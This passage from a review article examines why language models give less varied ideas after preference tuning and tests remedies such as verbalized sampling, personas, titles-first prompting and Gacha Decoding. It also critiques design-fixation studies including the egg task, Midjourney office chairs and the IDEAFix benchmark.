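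Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Design ideas have no answer key, so nobody can separate right from wrong in the same way, but some of a base model's variety in ideation is surely nonsense too.

The results for short stories most closely resemble variant generation. The Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both tuned versions. The Think version's wording became more varied even as its stories became more alike. A language model acting as judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a user who reads one story at a time sees only an improvement.

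### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name, which is to change the prompt. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes with the probability of each. The reasoning is that a sharpened model returns the most typical response to any request. If asked for one joke, it returns one particular joke, but if asked for a distribution, it has to return several. The researchers tested the method on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows the average embedding distance multiplied by 100, with human ratings of diversity in brackets, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

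| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

For jokes, nearly all the gain comes from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities, but raters noticed a clearer benefit from the probabilities in poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. Users can increase the effect by asking only for answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.01.

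The probabilities the model writes beside its answers are generated text, but they aren't arbitrary. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to name US states with probabilities, the stated distribution had a divergence of 0.14 from how often the states appear in a large web corpus. Asking for one state fifty times gave a distribution with a divergence of 0.54.

The Tulu 3 models are another family with a public copy from each training stage. In an experiment on them, the diversity score for ordinary requests fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after preference tuning. Prompting with verbalized sampling raised it to about 15, two-thirds of the base model's score. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone. The only such change tested in that paper was suppressing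 the model's working text before the answer. This did not increase diversity, but it is weak evidence about prompts that ask for variety.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to the method. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage within a hundred answers with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested three fairly small models on symbolic puzzles with several solutions. Randomising how the puzzle was presented broadened the answers by 23 to 25 points more than verbalized sampling did. Neither these tests nor the original experiments involved inventing a product. Asking for many answers at once seems to help, and the benefit of adding probabilities seems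 to depend on the task and the model.

### Why raising the temperature helps little

In the formula for preference tuning, an exponent of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. A temperature of 2 would cancel it only if programs applied temperature to whole answers, in which case probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 would return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But programs apply temperature to one token at a time, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines it, so a higher setting disturbs grammar and detail as well as the choice between a sleeve and a heater.

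Raising the temperature can do severe damage because a vocabulary contains so many unsuitable tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the only sensible next token has a probability of 99.9%, and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1% evenly. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable tokens together have a probability of about 32%, and at 2, about 91%. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, so text usually breaks down at higher temperatures than in this example, but for the same reason.

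Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o generate ideas for fitness products at different temperatures. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of category combinations among 990 ideas from 89 to 97, while 990 human ideas covered 209. At 2.0, the text was often too garbled to classify.

Discarding improbable tokens before each draw prevents the breakdown. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 and 91 percentage points in two models that could draw any token. It made no difference to a third, Qwen3-1.7B, which draws only from the 20 most probable tokens. The difference in sampling is the likely reason, though the models differ in other ways too. However, truncation also stops the program from ever drawing a discarded token, even one that would have started a good idea.

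Raising the temperature does add some variety in other settings. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that diversity rose steadily with temperature, but that reasoning in a mixture of languages at 1.0 gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at 2.0. *Verbalized Sampling* found that higher temperatures made poems more diverse but generally lowered their quality. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that conversations between several models usually moved furthest from their starting point at intermediate temperatures. At the highest temperature, the conversations lost coherence and could no longer develop a distinct direction.

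### Similar answers from different companies

If developers train on much the same web text and then sharpen the result, their models should favour similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, chosen from 26,000 that people had sent to a chatbot. About 15% of the 26,000 asked for brainstorming or ideas. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0.

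When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average cosine similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues concluded that combining models may not bring real variety. They suggest shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes, but could not determine the cause because the companies don't publish their training data.

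Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the similarity of about 0.8 with 15 newer models but disputed its meaning. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

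The re-analysis undermines the similarity scores more than the claim that models share favourites. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, it found a river in 80.5% of the newer models' answers and in 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original models. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it just as often, but neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

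They also tested five rewordings of the request, such as one that asks for an unexpected source of inspiration. All five raised the embedding measures of diversity. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, so the rewordings did not clearly add new concepts.

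Mixing models looks more promising for product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) collected 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the combined set was nearly as diverse as a set of human ideas. However, the study measured diversity by average embedding distance, so differences in style between the four companies' models may account for part of the gain. Several later models also produced more diverse ideas than an early version of GPT-4, though there was no steady trend. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer models started from a narrower range of ideas.

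### Training that preserves or rewards diversity

Users can change only the prompt and the sampling, while developers can change what training rewards. In the formula, developers can reduce the weight on typicality, keep the model closer to its base, or add a reward for being different. Most published methods add such a reward, and *Creative Priming* (2026) sorts them by where they add it.

Some methods change the preference data. They pair a good, rare answer with a more common one, rather than a better answer with a worse one as in ordinary tuning, so that training makes the rare answer more probable. Other methods have the model write a group of answers and score the group. DARLING uses a trained model to sort the answers by meaning and rewards those that differ from the rest. Diversity Quality Optimization uses a determinant, which for two answers with similarity $s$ is $1 - s^2$. This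 is nearly zero for two foam sleeves and close to 1 for unrelated ideas. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also describes a method that trains a model to put several different answers into one response without being asked for a list.

Any training that rewards a model for different ideas must also keep it from producing nonsense. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) makes diversity the main goal and sets a minimum quality that every story must meet. This approach suits early design better than the usual single score, because a designer wants forty workable principles more than forty polished versions of the best one.

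*CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains a tuned model on 12,000 example answers instead of using a diversity reward. It generates each answer by switching back and forth between a base model, which supplies variety, and its tuned version, which keeps the text on course. The Olmo results give some reason to expect this to work, because the breadth of the example answers there had a large effect on how much diversity remained.

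For ideation, the diversity measure matters as much as the training method. A model rewarded for embedding distance can increase its reward by varying its vocabulary, and the Olmo stories show that variety in wording and variety in content can change in opposite directions. A reward based on groups of equivalent answers is harder to satisfy this way, provided the woollen sleeve and the foam sleeve fall in the same group. Work on these methods has mainly covered stories, general requests and mathematics, where the groups reflect plot, topic or method of solution, whereas a designer would need groups based on working principle.

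## Repetition between sessions and narrowing within a session

If a hundred people each ask a language model for ten product ideas, the combined list can be narrow in two ways. All hundred sessions may return much the same ten ideas, or each session may return ten versions of a single idea. If every session opens with an insulated soup cup, the sessions need different starting points. A session that moves from a foam sleeve to a woollen sleeve to a quilted sleeve instead needs a way to keep its early ideas from shaping the later ones.

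Early experiments often couldn't distinguish repetition between sessions from narrowing within a session. Penn Today describes one in which only 6% of the ideas from a group using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% in a group working without it. Knowledge at Wharton notes that participants had often typed similar prompts, which may explain some of the overlap. Other studies compared many ideas from one session with one or two ideas from each of many people.

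Deng and colleagues, who developed the fitness-product categories described earlier, designed their experiments to separate repetition between sessions from narrowing within a session. They attribute the repetition to a lack of knowledge partitioning (the division of knowledge among people) and the narrowing to fixation. People who have just named several US states find it harder to recall the rest, and Deng and colleagues expect something similar when a model writes a list. The first version of their paper, *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas*, reported four studies in February 2026, and the current version reports two.

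They measure repetition between sessions from the first ideas alone, and narrowing by the slope, the number of new categories per idea.

### People and GPT-4o compared

For Study 1, Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They kept 99 after excluding anyone who spent more than 10% of the time on other screens and so might have looked for help. They also ran 99 separate sessions with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each participant, and GPT-4o in each session, proposed ten fitness products, one at a time.

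Two more sets of 99 sessions used persona prompts, which tell the model to generate ideas from the point of view of a described person. One set used well-known people from the fitness industry and the other used ordinary people. In the table, the values for first ideas are averages over random groups of ten people or ten sessions.

| Source of ideas | Combinations among all ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | Slope |
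|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 8.71 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o, fitness innovators | 164 | 12.32 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.05 | 0.875 |

Without personas, GPT-4o covered fewer than half as many combinations as people did. Each combination came up about eleven times among its 990 ideas, compared with about five times among the human ideas. Yet the slopes were almost identical, at about 1, which means that ten ideas cover roughly twelve categories. A typical session was therefore about as broad as a typical person. GPT-4o covered fewer combinations overall because its sessions covered much the same categories, whereas different people covered different ones. This overlap between sessions was already present in their first ideas.

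Deng and colleagues take the low slopes as a sign of fixation in both people and models, since both are far below the maximum of 3. But even random labels would fall well short of that maximum. If every category were equally likely, ten ideas would cover about 19 of the 28 categories and the slope would be about 1.75. A slope of 1.02 is still well below that, but it doesn't show that the early ideas cause the narrowness, because a model might tend to produce ideas in the same few categories whatever the conversation already contains.

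A better test compares ideas from long sessions with ideas from sessions that each produce only one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* did this with GPT-4o, asking for products that college students could buy for under $50. The diversity score (the average embedding distance) was 0.452 for single-idea sessions and 0.679 for ideas drawn from long ones, so the model's ideas were more varied when its earlier ideas were in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found much the same with NoveltyBench. Keeping the previous answers in the conversation and asking for a different one roughly matched the diversity of human writers, while rewording the request helped only slightly.

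The fitness data follow this pattern. Two first ideas from default sessions differed on 1.55 of the three dimensions on average, but two ideas from anywhere in the sessions differed on 2.05. Most sessions therefore start at the same point and slowly spread out from it. The model may still be fixated on the early ideas in a session, but asking for another idea in the same session is likely to work better for a user than starting again with the same prompt.

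### Why personas help between sessions and hurt within them

Deng and colleagues drew the 99 ordinary personas at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented identities. They included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, an award-winning ink chemist and a newcomer to software engineering. Few had anything to do with fitness. These personas were enough for GPT-4o to reach the human total of 208 combinations, and its first ideas covered about as many categories as people's first ideas did.

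A persona gives a session something like the private knowledge a person brings to the task. It changes the text before the first idea, and so changes which ideas are probable. But the description stays in the conversation and influences all ten answers. One persona is a student who enjoys Zumba, and a session with that persona might keep returning to dance. The drop in slope from 1.023 to 0.875 means a session covers a little over one category fewer in ten ideas. The total across sessions still rises because the sessions overlap much less. *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* reports a similar trade-off in fiction, where ten personas produced a varied pool of 300 story plots but each persona's plots were very similar to one another.

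The fitness innovators did less well as personas because their backgrounds are similar. Deng and colleagues compiled the list with ChatGPT, and it includes founders of Peloton, Fitbit and Oura. The descriptions mention connected bikes, wearable trackers and sleep measurement, which direct the model to products that already dominate the industry. The innovators share an industry and the ordinary people don't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of creativity from that of varied backgrounds, and it doesn't show that creative people make poor personas. Inventors from a hundred different fields might do as well as the ordinary personas or better.

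The advantage of ordinary personas is also smaller in newer models. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two kinds of persona produced equally varied first ideas, although ordinary personas still covered more combinations overall. In both models, the innovator personas lowered the slope about as much as ordinary personas did. Deng and colleagues suggested that descriptions of famous founders restrict a session less because they are broader, but that explanation can hold only for GPT-4o.

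They recommend judging a set of personas by how widely its first ideas spread rather than by how detailed or realistic each persona is. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Breaking Homogeneity*. They asked the model Gemma 4 for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a tin can. Random personas raised the diversity of the answers by 8.7%. Personas evolved to lie far apart in embedding space raised it by 78.8%, while the usefulness of the answers fell by about 5%. Across all the persona sets they tried on this task, however, the spread of the persona descriptions was only loosely related to the spread of the answers (a correlation of 0.40, with a confidence interval that includes zero), so it is safer to check the ideas themselves.

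Making personas different from one another increases the diversity of ideas more than making them strange. In the experiments on student products, a varied set of students gave more diverse ideas than a set that included a Mars colonist, a time traveller and a sentient cloud. A set of nearly identical business undergraduates gave the least diverse ideas. The strange personas moved the ideas away from what people had suggested, but the ideas clustered again in the new region. Irrelevant text had very little effect. Putting a random Shakespeare sonnet before the request raised GPT-4o's diversity score from 0.679 to 0.686, compared with 0.757 for the varied students and 0.773 for human ideas.

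Personas can also reduce variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reanalysed an earlier contest for business ideas about reusing and recycling materials, in which people worked with GPT-4. Random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons. In one, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.56. The contrast with the fitness results is unexplained, so it makes sense to compare a batch of first ideas with and without personas.

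### Titles-first prompting

Study 2 tested a remedy for narrowing within a session. In titles-first prompting, the model lists short idea titles, revises them so that they differ more, and only then expands them into full ideas. Deng and colleagues, like several other researchers, call this chain-of-thought prompting. They say it should work because short titles leave less text to influence what follows, and because the instruction to make the ideas different counteracts the model's tendency to give typical answers.

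They tried the procedure on GPT-4o, with and without ordinary personas, and on a new group of 83 people. To keep the totals comparable, they used only the first 83 people or sessions from each of the other conditions.

| Source of ideas | Combinations, one idea at a time | Combinations, titles first | Slope, one idea at a time | Slope, titles first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 | 1.020 | 1.035 |
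| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 | 1.023 | 1.354 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 0.875 | 1.067 |

Titles-first prompting helped the model considerably but made no clear difference to people. With this prompting and ordinary personas, the model produced 22% more combinations than people working normally.

Deng and colleagues suggest that people can't escape a line of thought just because someone tells them to, much as people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. A more mundane explanation is that paid participants had little reason to rewrite ten ideas. The researchers asked for more distinct ideas but let participants simply add detail to any idea that already felt unique. The experiment shows that this survey procedure didn't help people, but it doesn't rule out that people could benefit from revising a list of titles.

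The model's lead over people also depends on the measure. The personas with titles-first prompting covered 27 of the 28 categories and people covered all 28, so the model's lead is in combinations of categories. People scored higher on the embedding measure that compares each idea with the average of all the others, with 11.6 against 10.1 for the best GPT-4o condition.

More seriously, Study 2 changed both the prompt and the number of ideas per request. In Study 1, GPT-4o wrote one complete idea per request, with its earlier ideas in view. With titles-first prompting, it wrote all ten ideas in a single answer. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) treats these as separate ways of generating a set, and there is no reason to assume they give equal variety. Study 2 did not test ten ideas in one answer without the titles step, so the increase in slope from 1.023 to 1.354 combines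 the effects of the batch, the titles and the revision. The persona version also contained extra steps, such as considering what the persona would value in a fitness product.

In a robustness check addressing the difference, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the finished ideas from Study 1, which it had written one at a time, and asked it to make them bolder and more different from one another. The slope rose to 1.105 without personas. With personas it rose from 0.875 to 0.930, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Combinations rose from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them. These gains are about a quarter of those in the main experiment. GPT-4o with personas still produced more combinations than people did, 203 to 196, but that lead is smaller than the change of 16 in the human total when a different model assigned the labels.

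The check supports the claim that an instruction to revise broadens a session, at least without personas. It doesn't test the effect of the titles, because the model revised complete sentences. The other three-quarters of the gain could come from the titles, from writing everything in one answer, or from both. The experiments on student products suggest that writing everything in one answer matters a good deal. GPT-4o produced ten ideas per request in both conditions of those experiments, and titles-first prompting raised its diversity score only from 0.679 to 0.698. The experiments used a different product category and an embedding measure, so they can't settle the question, but they are a reason to expect a smaller effect from the titles than Study 2 suggests.

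The wording of the revision step also matters. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* also had GPT-4o revise each of 100 ideas twice, with the instruction to make it bolder. Diversity fell to 0.575, and many of the revised products now had a scent. The instruction doesn't require the model to compare an idea with the rest of the list, so the model can apply the same notion of boldness to every idea. Prompts taken from design methods have a similar limitation. In *IDEAFix* (2026), they made ideas more novel but left the outputs much alike. Titles-first prompting probably helps because the model compares the ideas with each other.

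### Newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated both studies with gpt-5.6-sol, a reasoning model accessed in August 2026, and with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the same prompts, personas and categories. The totals below come from all 99 sessions.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in ten first ideas, no persona | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 |
| Combinations, no persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
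| Slope, no persona | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.992 |
| Categories in ten first ideas, ordinary personas | 14.05 | 14.11 | 13.05 |
| Combinations, personas and titles first | 264 | 274 | 263 |

The first ideas from gpt-5.6-sol covered 4.22 categories, close to the minimum of three that ten identical ideas would cover, one for each dimension. Separate sessions therefore began with nearly the same product. The model's slope is almost the same as GPT-4o's. An overall diversity score would show only that the newer model is somewhat less varied, while the separate measures show that the drop in variety from GPT-4o is at the start of the session.

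Part of the cause may be the reasoning newer models do before answering. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that switching on reasoning made research ideas less varied and less like human ones in both comparisons. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, the share of ideas built on bridging existing lines of work rose from 52% to 59%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasons before answering, and its first ideas were as varied as GPT-4o's. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for reliability and following instructions concentrates a model on one preferred opening.

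Changing the prompt restored most of the missing variety. Ordinary personas raised the number of categories covered by gpt-5.6-sol's first ideas from 4.22 to 13.05, not far below the human figure of 14.29. Combining personas with titles-first prompting produced the most combinations in all three models.

The replications are less consistent with the claim that titles-first prompting affects only what happens within a session. The method raised the variety of first ideas slightly in GPT-4o (8.71 to 9.28), nearly doubled it in gpt-5.6-sol (4.22 to 8.25) and lowered it in Gemini (9.14 to 7.11). The first idea in the final list has already been revised alongside nine others, so it is no longer a clean measure of where the session started.

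### Choosing starting points without personas

A persona moves a session's starting point only indirectly, because nobody knows beforehand which products a retired politician will lead to. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, set the directions explicitly. One request asks the model for five broad directions for answering the task, and separate requests then generate 150 ideas, divided equally among the five. They tested this method on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with short stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects. The method produced some of the most diverse sets of ideas in their tests and cost much less than methods that generate a full set and then rewrite it. Even without directions, asking for an answer that would stand out from other likely answers raised the average embedding distance by 0.04 to 0.06.

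*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random number generator to make choices instead of the model. The model first names a series of decisions that will shape the answer. For each decision, it lists several options and the generator picks one. The options for each new decision depend on the earlier picks. For the soup brief, the first decision might be whether to insulate the soup, heat it, store heat beside it or shorten the journey. If the generator picks heating, the next list might include quicklime, a candle and body heat. A model that strongly prefers insulation will still produce a heater in about a quarter of the sessions, as long as it lists heating as an option.

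On open-ended chat requests to Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers from Gacha Decoding covered as wide a range as 256 answers from simple list requests. The advantage over persona prompts was larger, at eleven to one. Diversity under ordinary repeated sampling tended to fall as models became more capable, in line with the gpt-5.6-sol result, but it rose with Gacha Decoding because more capable models follow the procedure more faithfully.

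Plain lists therefore beat personas in these tests, the opposite of the result for student products. This may be because Geng and colleagues tuned the length of their lists and told the model to make the answers distinct. Neither team tested physical product design in its main experiments, but both methods let a designer make the working principle the first thing chosen, which a random persona doesn't.

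### One product category and a taxonomy built by models

All of Deng and colleagues' ideas are for fitness products, a field in which "add a sensor and an app" is an obvious answer to almost any request. Default sessions might overlap less in a field without such a template. The work on student products partly replicates the results. People's ideas were again the most varied, followed by those from random personas, titles-first prompting and the default prompt. That study did not test personas and titles-first prompting together, so the evidence that a model can exceed human variety comes only from fitness products. Style explains little of the gap in the student-product study, since at least 80% of the difference in similarity remained after a language model had rewritten the human ideas and those from an early GPT-4 in one uniform style.

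The category system is a further source of doubt. When the researchers revised Claude's first version, they added categories for frequent kinds of idea that had no theme, such as furniture and outdoor installations. A product type that only a few people proposed could therefore become a category that counts in people's favour. GPT-4o also labelled its own ideas, but this mattered little for the ranking. With Gemini's labels, the default sessions had 90 combinations instead of 89 and still came last. Both models used the same 28 categories, though, so their agreement doesn't show that other categories would give the same result. The categories also leave out how a product works, so the extra combinations that personas bring don't necessarily contain new working principles.

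Deng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the extra ideas. In the study of student products, the further a human idea was from GPT-4's nearest idea, the less willing potential customers were to buy the product, which suggests that some of the ideas only people had were less appealing.

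## Tests for fixation on design problems

Design researchers have tests that come closer to the working principle than the fitness categories do. They had used some of these tests on people for years before anyone gave them to a language model, and for those tests there is a record of what people usually answer.

### The egg task

In 2014 Agogué and colleagues published a test of fixation that has since become standard. Participants usually get ten minutes to write down as many original ways as possible to keep a hen's egg from breaking in a ten-metre fall.

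Researchers sort the answers into ten categories. Agogué and colleagues derived these from C-K theory, an account of design that separates what designers know from the concepts they are still developing. The three familiar categories are cushioning the fall, protecting the egg and slowing the fall, and they cover nearly 80% of people's ideas across many studies. The other seven, called expansive, are acting before the fall, acting after it, interrupting it, using living creatures, using the egg's natural properties, changing the egg and changing its surroundings. A mattress on the ground is a familiar answer, while a trained falcon or a frozen egg is an expansive one.

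Desdevises (2025), in *The paradox of creativity in generative AI*, gave the task to GPT-4o in twelve separate sessions. Desdevises prompted the model in French, telling it that it was a designer and asking for as many original solutions as possible, then compared its lists with those of 47 people (average age 19) from an earlier experiment. The table gives the median for each group. The model's figures come from resampling its twelve lists.

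| Median per list | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 7 | 30 |
| Categories covered, out of ten | 4 | 6 |
| Familiar ideas | 5 | 22.5 |
| Expansive ideas | 2 | 6 |
| Share of familiar ideas | 71% | 79% |

The model wrote about four times as many ideas as a person, in much the same mix. The difference between 71% and 79% could easily be due to chance. Desdevises also compared the model with the averages of eight earlier studies and reported that the model was significantly more fixated than people, with 76% familiar ideas against 72%. But that test treats fifty resamplings of the same twelve lists as fifty new observations. The resampled averages have a standard deviation of three percentage points, so a gap of four points could again be due to chance.

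The model's wider range of categories is less impressive given the length of its lists. People covered four categories in seven ideas, while the model took about thirty ideas to cover six. Longer lists cover more categories whoever writes them, and people's ideas tend to become less common as they go on, so people with more time might have caught up. Comparing the first seven ideas in every list would be fairer. A user may still care more about the total number of expansive ideas, which was six for the model and two for people, but has to find the model's six among more than twenty familiar ones.

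GPT-4o's ratings of its own ideas were little help in telling expansive ideas from familiar ones. When Desdevises asked it to rate their creativity from 1 to 7, familiar ideas received a median of 5.23 and expansive ones 5.34, which isn't a reliable difference. The 47 people rated their own ideas lower, at 3.92 for familiar ideas and 4.21 for expansive ones. The averages from earlier studies were 3.65 and 4.11. People therefore rated expansive ideas as more creative, but by less than half a point.

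A request for unusual ideas changes which text a model is likely to produce, whether or not the model could judge the result. Desdevises is therefore mistaken in arguing that telling a model to avoid conventional ideas would probably not work because a model that can't recognise an original idea can't favour it. Requests for unusual ideas had some effect in the IDEAFix experiments described below.

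The egg task's categories are so broad that an inventive answer can count as familiar. A parachute, a balloon and a set of rotors, for example, all count as slowing the fall, though they work by different principles. The categories also don't show whether an answer would work. And because dropping an egg is a popular school exercise, the training text probably contains many descriptions of parachutes and padded boxes, so a model might show more fixation here than on a brief that few people have written about.

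Bordas, Le Masson and Weil (2025), in *Switching Perspectives*, used the same task to study people working with a generative model. They interviewed experts in design theory to form hypotheses, then tested them experimentally. People with access to a model produced more ideas. The model didn't prevent fixation, but it could help people explore further. This fits the results from GPT-4o alone, since a longer list with the same mix contains more expansive ideas as well as more familiar ones.

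### Office chairs by GPT-4o and Midjourney

The egg task tests for a known set of familiar answers, but most briefs have no such set. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for fixation in responses to an open product brief by comparing generated designs with award-winning ones.

Under an adaptation of Crilly and Cardoso's broad definition, a generative model is fixated when it explores only a restricted range of designs because of "unconscious bias stemming from technical aspects and human factors". The technical causes are unbalanced training data and the model's structure. The human causes include badly written prompts and a mismatch between the designer's and the model's interpretations of the problem. The definition covers both the behaviour and its causes. If a badly written prompt leads to ten similar chairs, the model counts as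 fixated, even though a better prompt might have produced ten different ones.

Ten designers aged 20 to 26 each spent half an hour designing innovative office chairs. Chen and colleagues call them novices, though half had at least five years of design experience. The designers used GPT-4o for descriptions and the image generator Midjourney for pictures, and could also use a method from the researchers for merging two concepts into one. They submitted 96 designs in total, which the researchers compared with 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design contest.

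For the text, the researchers extracted keywords about function and appearance. The contest entries contained 398 different keywords and GPT-4o's descriptions contained 266, with 86 in both. They then calculated

$$P = \frac{U}{U+S},$$

where $U$ is the number of keywords found in only one of the two sets and $S$ the number found in both. This gives about 78% for the contest entries and 68% for GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues interpret as greater novelty and diversity in the human designs.

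The formula can't support that interpretation. $S$ is 86 for both sets, so $P$ is always higher for the set with more distinct keywords, and a larger body of text usually has more of them. The contest entries contained 1,104 keywords counting repeats, against 712 in GPT-4o's descriptions. Distinct keywords made up a slightly larger share of the total in GPT-4o's descriptions (0.37 against 0.36), but that ratio tends to be higher for shorter texts, so it doesn't show that the model was more diverse either.

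The images give somewhat better evidence. Chen and colleagues computed embeddings of the pictures and found that Midjourney's chairs were closer together than the contest chairs in shape (by about 15%) and colour (17%), but hardly closer in texture (2%) or overall (1%). All four differences were statistically significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it used thousands of pairs made from the same two hundred or so images. Camera angle may also explain some of the gap in shape, since only two of the 96 generated pictures showed a chair from the front and most of the others used an angle of about 45 degrees.

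The comparison also has no group of designers who worked without the models. The contest entries came from many design teams working over long periods, and the contest itself may have favoured unusual chairs. The other 96 designs came from ten people working for half an hour each, with the same two tools and the same suggested method. Ten people sketching by hand for that long might also have produced chairs that looked alike. Chen and colleagues left out a hand-sketching group because nobody can draw photorealistic chairs in half an hour.

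The examples from the sessions are more informative than the totals. In each one, GPT-4o connected a new starting point to a concept it uses often. One designer asked for a cloud-themed chair, hoping for something soft, and the model described the sleek furniture of a technology office, apparently because "cloud" also refers to computing. Another asked for a bamboo chair and got one with an ergonomic structure. A third noticed that words such as "modular", "adaptive" and "sensors" kept appearing even when the starting point was a yoga ball.

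GPT-4o also tended to describe a theme without turning it into a structure. Asked for a chair based on a puzzle, it proposed interlocking pieces that people could assemble and take apart, but the designer remarked that how this would work "remains a question". Consistent with this criticism, contest entries named parts such as legs, seats and frames about 209 times per hundred designs, compared with 143 times for GPT-4o. Legs alone were mentioned 47 times per hundred contest entries and 10 times per hundred of the model's descriptions. Chen and colleagues treat this vagueness as a form of fixation. It would be better to treat vagueness and fixation separately, because a vague description may contain an unusual idea.

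### IDEAFix: attributes and prompts from design methods

The chair experiment used one brief and let each designer write their own prompts, so it can't show which requests reduce or worsen fixation. *IDEAFix*, a collection of tests released in June 2026, varies the brief, its wording and the method the model is told to follow.

The test set has 81 briefs: 26 for products, 15 for services, 26 for strategies and 14 for procedures. The briefs include an irrigation system, buying a train ticket online, messages for a political campaign and promoting diversity in a university. Eleven are classic tasks from creativity research, including the egg task. Each brief comes in a plain version and six versions with an added adjective, which makes 567 tasks. The adjectives are traditional, atypical or surprising for the subject, and either positive or negative. For the irrigation system, a traditional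 positive adjective might be "efficient" and a surprising negative one "jealous". GPT-5 proposed the adjectives, and experts in ethics and innovation chose among them.

Each task goes to the models with 25 different prompts. Two are control prompts, which simply ask for diverse and creative solutions. Fifteen others put an established method into words:

- Brainstorming asks people to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones and postpone criticism.
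- C-K theory has designers alternate between extending a concept and adding the knowledge they need to develop it.
- TRIZ, which originated in the Soviet Union, restates a problem as a conflict between two requirements and resolves it with general principles drawn from patents.
- Design thinking begins with users' needs and frustrations and reframes the problem before anyone proposes solutions.

Another three prompts ask the model to imagine future scenarios and find solutions that suit them. One uses SCAMPER, a checklist for altering an existing product by substituting, combining, adapting, modifying, finding another use, eliminating or reversing. The last four were new prompts for language models and aim to get the model away from its usual categories. One has the model generate ideas, sort them into categories and then look for ideas outside those categories.

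The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B, all from 2025 or earlier. Each answered every input three times.

The main score in *IDEAFix* is called novelty, but it measures how far an idea is from what the models produce by default. If $C$ is the set of ideas that the control prompts produced for the plain brief, an idea with embedding $e$ scores

$$N(e) = \min_{c \in C}\bigl(1 - \cos(e, c)\bigr),$$

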